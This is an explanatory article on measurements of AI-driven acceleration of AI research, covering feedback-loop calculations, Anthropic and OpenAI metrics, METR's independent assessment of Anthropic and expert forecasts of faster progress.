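Even if Henrich is right, Tasmania is a poor guide to the modern world. If the world's population fell to 1 billion, as in the lowest projections for 2300, it would still be about 250,000 times as large as Tasmania's was. People can also write down much of what they know, and computers can copy software and AI models exactly.

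The risk is greater for skills that are hard to write down and that few people practise. Chip manufacturing, for example, depends on specialists with years of experience, so the relevant N may be a few thousand people even in a world of billions. A war or a long break in production could destroy such knowledge, and people would have to rediscover some of it before making the most advanced chips again. If machines took over research, people might also lose the ability to do it. AI could keep improving, but people would find it much harder to resume research if the machines failed or had to be switched off.

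## What do measurements of AI research show so far?

By late 2026, AI was probably speeding up AI research, and outside investigators concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. That doesn't show that the acceleration can sustain itself. In a rough public calculation, the feedback loop is a little over half as strong as it would need to be, but plausible changes to the inputs could reverse that result.

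### How strong is the feedback loop?

Cunningham and colleagues divide the loop into three links. Better algorithms make AI more capable, more capable AI adds to research effort, and more research effort produces better algorithms. The strength of the whole loop is the product of the strengths of the three links. If that product is above 1, progress can accelerate without more people or computers.

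To link algorithms to capability, they use the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Models trained with ten times as much compute score about 15 points higher. The equations use natural logarithms, so this becomes 6.5 points per unit of the natural logarithm of training compute. They assume that a tenfold improvement in algorithms has the same effect as a tenfold increase in training compute.

One estimate puts the return to research effort on algorithms, r, at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year.

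Nobody has measured the remaining link well, so they calculate how strong it would have to be. If u is the proportional rise in research effort from one more ECI point, the condition is

1 × u × 6.5 > 1, which gives u > 0.154

Each ECI point therefore has to raise research effort by more than about 15%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than its predecessor, Opus 4.7. By this calculation, Anthropic would have met the condition if switching to Opus 4.8 had made its research that much more productive.

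Cunningham and colleagues then estimate u from the recent past. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 together with its coding tool, Claude Code. At that time, it was unclear whether AI made engineers faster at all. By early 2026, Anthropic's staff were reporting that AI had made them about four times as productive. If the whole gain came from those 16 points, then

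u = ln 4 / 16 = 1.386 / 16 = 0.087

or about 9% per point. The strength of the loop is 1 × 0.087 × 6.5 = 0.56, which is below 1.

A loop of this strength amplifies progress but can't sustain it. Suppose researchers improve the algorithms by 10%. AI gains 0.65 ECI points, which raises research effort by 5.6% and eventually improves the algorithms by another 5.6%. The next round adds 3.2% and the one after that 1.8%. The total improvement levels off at about 23%. If each ECI point raised research effort by 15%, every round would add another 10%.

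### Doubts about the inputs

The threshold of 15% depends on r. The table shows what it would be for other values, keeping the 6.5 fixed.

| r | Where the value comes from | Required rise in effort per ECI point |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | Efficiency gains in small models | 38% |
| 0.7 | Efficiency gains in large models | 22% |
| 1 | Cunningham and colleagues | 15% |
| 1.2 | Forethought's central estimate for software | 13% |
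| 2.1 | Algorithms that improve tenfold a year | 7% |

The threefold yearly improvement in algorithms is a 2024 estimate for pre-training alone. Cunningham and colleagues also cite an estimate of tenfold a year for the whole process of building a model. If research effort still tripled, r would be 2.1, and a 9% gain per point would be more than enough for self-sustaining acceleration.

But research effort may have grown more than threefold too. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute devoted to running coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months. The calculation leaves out this growth because outsiders don't know how much OpenAI spends on running these models compared with salaries and experiments.

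The 6.5 figure is better measured, but it may be too high if training compute stops growing. Gundlach and colleagues found that some important algorithms bring large gains only in large training runs.

The fourfold productivity gain is the least reliable number in this calculation, and Cunningham and colleagues think it is very likely too high. Anthropic's staff gave that figure for Claude Mythos Preview, while the 16 points are for Opus 4.8. The figure also covers only people's output, and people are just one input to research. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models. If human work has a one-third weight in research effort, a fourfold gain raises total effort by a factor of only 4^(1/3), or 1.6. That is 2.9% per point, which lowers the strength of the loop to 0.19.

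The 9% is also an average over a period in which the effect was probably increasing. Cunningham and colleagues point out that moving from GPT-4 to GPT-5 raised research productivity much more than moving from GPT-1 to GPT-2. If the first eight of the 16 points made staff 1.3 times as productive, and the next eight raised that to four times, the gain per point would be 3% in the first half and 14% in the second, close to the threshold.

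In a note on the paper, two of its authors, Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham of METR, call the calibration "very loose" and a first draft. They can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

### What the companies measure

Anthropic and OpenAI publish their own measures of how much research AI does. Most of the figures below come from Anthropic. *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) reported a later figure in September, the share of research that Claude "leads".

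| Measure | Result | What counts | Who or what judged it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code written by Claude | Over 80% in May 2026, low single digits before February 2025 | Lines merged into Anthropic's codebase that the company can trace to Claude | Anthropic's tracking system |
| AI research that Claude "leads" | 26% in August 2026, under 1% in February | Work that Claude leads while people supervise it | Claude models |
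| Success on the most open-ended coding tasks | 76% in May 2026, up 50 points in six months | Sessions in which Claude clearly succeeded without corrections | A Claude model |
| Choosing the next research step | 64% in April 2026, 51% in November 2025 | Cases in which Claude's suggestion was better than the researcher's choice | A Claude model |
| OpenAI's "automated research intern" | Reached in September 2026 | Well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, under human direction | OpenAI |

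The code figure is the most objective of these. It may be too low, because Anthropic can't trace all the code Claude writes, and the rest of the total includes code that neither Claude nor a person wrote. Anthropic's leaders have put Claude's share at 90% or more, counting scripts and experimental code.

The share of research that Claude leads is a more relevant measure, but it comes from a company using its own models to rate its own work. It also doesn't measure how much faster the research went. If the 26% that Claude led were a share of the time people would have needed, and people did everything else at their old speed, Amdahl's law would cap the speed-up at 1.35 times. The true effect could be larger, since Claude also helps with work that people lead.

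For the test of research judgement, Anthropic chose 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn. One Claude model suggested what to do next, and another, which could see how the session ended, compared the suggestion with the researcher's choice. A choice that turned out badly is easier to beat than a typical one. Claude had clearly improved, but at 127 other moments, when the researcher's choice was already strong, the Claude judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

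OpenAI's "intern" works on problems that people choose. People still had to intervene in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks it completed successfully. OpenAI's next goal is an AI researcher by March 2028, and it reports "strong progress" towards this, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

### What agents achieve by themselves

AI does best when a program can check the results. Anthropic gives each new model the same code for training a small AI system and asks it to make the code run faster. Claude Opus 4 made it about three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. Anthropic warns that these speedups depend on how inefficient the original code is and don't apply to real training runs.

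Claude agents have also completed a more open-ended project on whether a weaker AI model can supervise a stronger one. Anthropic measured the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers recovered about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents designed every experiment themselves and recovered 97% in a combined 800 hours of work, using about $18,000 of computing power. But people had chosen the problem and decided how to score the results, and the agents' method didn't transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

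Other results are mixed. Cunningham and colleagues note that recent models generally do better on optimization problems than people who have 8 to 40 hours to work on them, but solve few complex debugging problems. They also cite a study of four attempts at autonomous research, which found weaknesses in both choosing ideas and carrying them out. In an earlier study, however, reviewers rated AI-generated research ideas highly compared with people's ideas, though an idea that reviewers like can still fail when tested.

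Cunningham and colleagues also observe that agents improving an algorithm by themselves may quickly run into diminishing returns, which many people have noticed informally. An agent that found a 52-fold speed-up in inefficient code might find little to improve in code that experts had already optimized.

### Why more code need not mean faster research

In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says this figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality.

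Researchers also spend time on work other than coding. In a July note, METR (2026) estimated what eight times as much code would mean for a researcher's total output. If researchers used to spend half of their time coding, and the elasticity of substitution between coding and their other work is 1, output rises by

8^0.5 = 2.83 times

METR also tried other elasticities, and every version gave more than a twofold gain. All of these estimates assume that each line of code is as useful as before. If the amount of useful code had only tripled, the same formula would give a 1.7-fold gain.

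A company's research depends on computing power as well as people. If researchers and computing power for experiments have equal weight, multiplying researchers' output by 2.83 multiplies total research effort by 2.83^0.5, or about 1.7. With a parallel-work parameter, λ, of 0.6, eight times as much code therefore speeds up algorithmic progress by a factor of only 1.7^0.6, or about 1.4.

More code can also create new bottlenecks. Anthropic reports that human code review became one as the amount of code grew, and that employees working with the best models now have far more ideas than the company can pursue. Some of the extra code does work that nobody would have done otherwise. In April 2026, Claude made over 800 fixes that greatly reduced one kind of error. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. No one would have spent that long on them, so the four years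 shouldn't be counted as research time saved.

Mythos Preview scored well above Anthropic's earlier trend. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd says he thinks AI was making researchers more productive by then, but probably not by enough to explain the jump. In an internal survey of 18 researchers, only one thought Mythos Preview could already replace an entry-level research scientist.

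### Asking people how much AI helps

The fourfold productivity gain comes from a March 2026 Anthropic poll of 130 research staff. The median respondent estimated that their output with Mythos Preview was about four times what they could have produced without AI on the same kind of projects. Anthropic expects the true gain was somewhat lower, partly because many respondents may not have thought carefully about possible biases.

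Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* is more critical. It asks exactly what the survey question was and how long people spent on it, and argues that Anthropic should either explain its own view of the speed-up or stop publishing such surveys. According to the post's title, a real fourfold gain would "radically shorten" its author's forecasts.

A survey of technical workers produced smaller figures (METR, 2026). Respondents thought AI had multiplied the value of their work by a median of 1.4 to 2, depending on the question, and their speed by 3. These estimates can both be true if AI mainly speeds up less valuable tasks. Respondents estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025, and expected that figure to be 2.5 in March 2027.

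METR's employees gave the lowest answers of any group. METR suspects that they remembered its earlier research, in which developers overestimated how much AI had helped them. The employees may have corrected for this bias in their own answers.

Experiments don't rely on people's impressions, but they have become harder to run. METR compares how long developers take on tasks with and without AI. In its second study, developers increasingly left out the tasks they expected AI to help with most, since they might have had to do them without it. METR (2026) therefore thinks its result is probably a lower bound on the true gain. METR also cut pay from $150 an hour in the first study to $50 in the second, which may have affected who took part.

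Surveys therefore probably overstate the gain, and this kind of experiment probably understates it. Neither measures how much faster a whole company improves its models.

### METR's investigation of Anthropic

The best evidence so far on a whole company comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. METR's staff worked with Anthropic for 11 weeks, from August to October. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data, including results for unreleased models.

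METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true figure were as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3 times. METR also guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration in October 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). If so, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.8 times the earlier rate. But METR thinks other causes played a large part when the acceleration began in late 2025.

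The main measurement uses Anthropic's own version of the ECI. Scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. If so, progress in algorithms must have sped up by more than the overall factor of 1.9, because part of the earlier progress came from compute. "Algorithms" here includes everything except training compute, such as better data and better ways of training models to reason. Suppose training compute grows 4.5-fold a year and algorithmic efficiency used to grow threefold. In natural logarithms, compute contributed 1.5 a year and algorithms 1.1, for a total of 2.6. Progress 1.9 times as fast means a total of 4.9. If compute still contributes 1.5, algorithms must contribute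 3.4, about three times as much as before, which means that efficiency would be growing about 30-fold a year.

An increase that large is a reason to check whether the index exaggerates the progress. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports several of METR's warnings. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, on which AI may be improving unusually fast. Growth from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make later progress look faster by comparison.

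METR also heard much larger claims from employees in informal polls in October. It considers the polls very weak evidence, because people answered with little effort and because one person's productivity gain is different from the company's. People using the most capable internal model said on average that it made them around 12 times as productive, double what staff had reported a few months earlier for Claude Mythos 5. Taken literally, a doubling would exceed the 15% threshold if the newer model scored less than 4.5 ECI points above Mythos 5.

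Most of the AI contribution came from models helping people. Employees told METR that fully autonomous work was not yet the main source of acceleration, although METR saw some signs that it would soon contribute more. If METR is right about the cause, partial automation had already made research much faster. Earlier in the year, METR (2026) had criticised Anthropic's February risk report for overlooking the possibility that AI research could accelerate substantially before full automation.

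Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information and removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepts that this makes METR's work harder to check. He says in a statement, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), that revealing what is driving the speed-up could help other companies go faster. METR says it took no payment for the assessment, apart from free use of Anthropic's models.

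### Was it twice as fast or not?

Anthropic's public risk report of August 2026 described a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR also read a private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that this version estimated the speed-up at just below 2 and said the true figure could plausibly be higher, although Anthropic thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR concluded the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration".

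The difference between 1.97 and 2 is tiny compared with the uncertainty. Anthropic's public statement was defensible as a description of its central estimate, but it made the company's answer seem much clearer than it was.

The measured acceleration also depends on which models are included. Anthropic's technical report on its Haiku 5.5 model gave an acceleration of 1.7 times, and METR got 1.9 because it added newer, unreleased models. Someone using only public models could easily miss recent acceleration, because the company uses its newest systems internally before anyone outside can test them.

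### Comparing Anthropic with the industry

The public ECI trend looks much steadier. Since September 2024, the best score from any company has risen by about 14 points a year, which is faster than before, but the rate has not clearly kept rising. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several curves to four measures of AI progress and tested how well each curve predicted data not used to fit it. It found strong evidence of acceleration in three of the measures, which it attributes to models trained to reason. A new training method can cause a jump like this even if AI did not help develop the method.

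When METR included models from all developers, its estimate of the acceleration fell from 1.9 to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations from METR. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later growth, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. A company that used to be behind can also speed up as it catches up or takes the lead, even if the best score in the industry rises at a steady rate.

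The measurements show that AI progress had not stalled or gone backwards by late 2026, and had not reached a ceiling at the level of 2024 or 2025 models. But a steady rise in ECI points fits both linear and exponential progress, and it can't rule out a ceiling just ahead.

The measurements also don't test the limit that population growth puts on human research. The leading companies' staff grew two- to threefold a year, by estimates that Cunningham and colleagues cite, while the world's population grew by about 1%. Because staff and chips both grew so fast, the measurements can't show whether any acceleration is self-sustaining either.

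### How researchers interpret the results

METR sees a significant risk that progress will accelerate further. It found no clear sign that limits on algorithms, computing power or data would hold Anthropic back over the next 12 months. But it changed its view of the bottlenecks several times as it received more information, and it isn't confident in its current view.

Some people expect much faster progress soon. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi thinks a naive extrapolation puts AI systems that design their own successors less than a year away. He also quotes Benjamin Todd, who extrapolated Anthropic's figures for the research Claude leads. On that trend, Claude would lead the company's internal research by mid-2027, and full automation could plausibly be near by the end of that year. But the February and August figures cover a short period for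 such a forecast, and the last tasks may be much harder to automate than the first.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but is speaking for herself, thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold its own safety policy sets for "dramatic acceleration". McCandlish agrees with many of METR's conclusions, including that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training by itself. He says it is hard to tell exactly how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research.

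The acceleration surprised some experienced forecasters. Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, according to thezvi. In August 2025, METR surveyed experts, who gave a median 20% chance that effective compute would be growing three times as fast by 2029, and forecasters with strong track records, who gave 8%. Cunningham and colleagues cite those forecasts as evidence that acceleration is plausible. A twofold acceleration at one company is a reason to think the probabilities were too low, although it falls short of the threefold acceleration in the forecasts.
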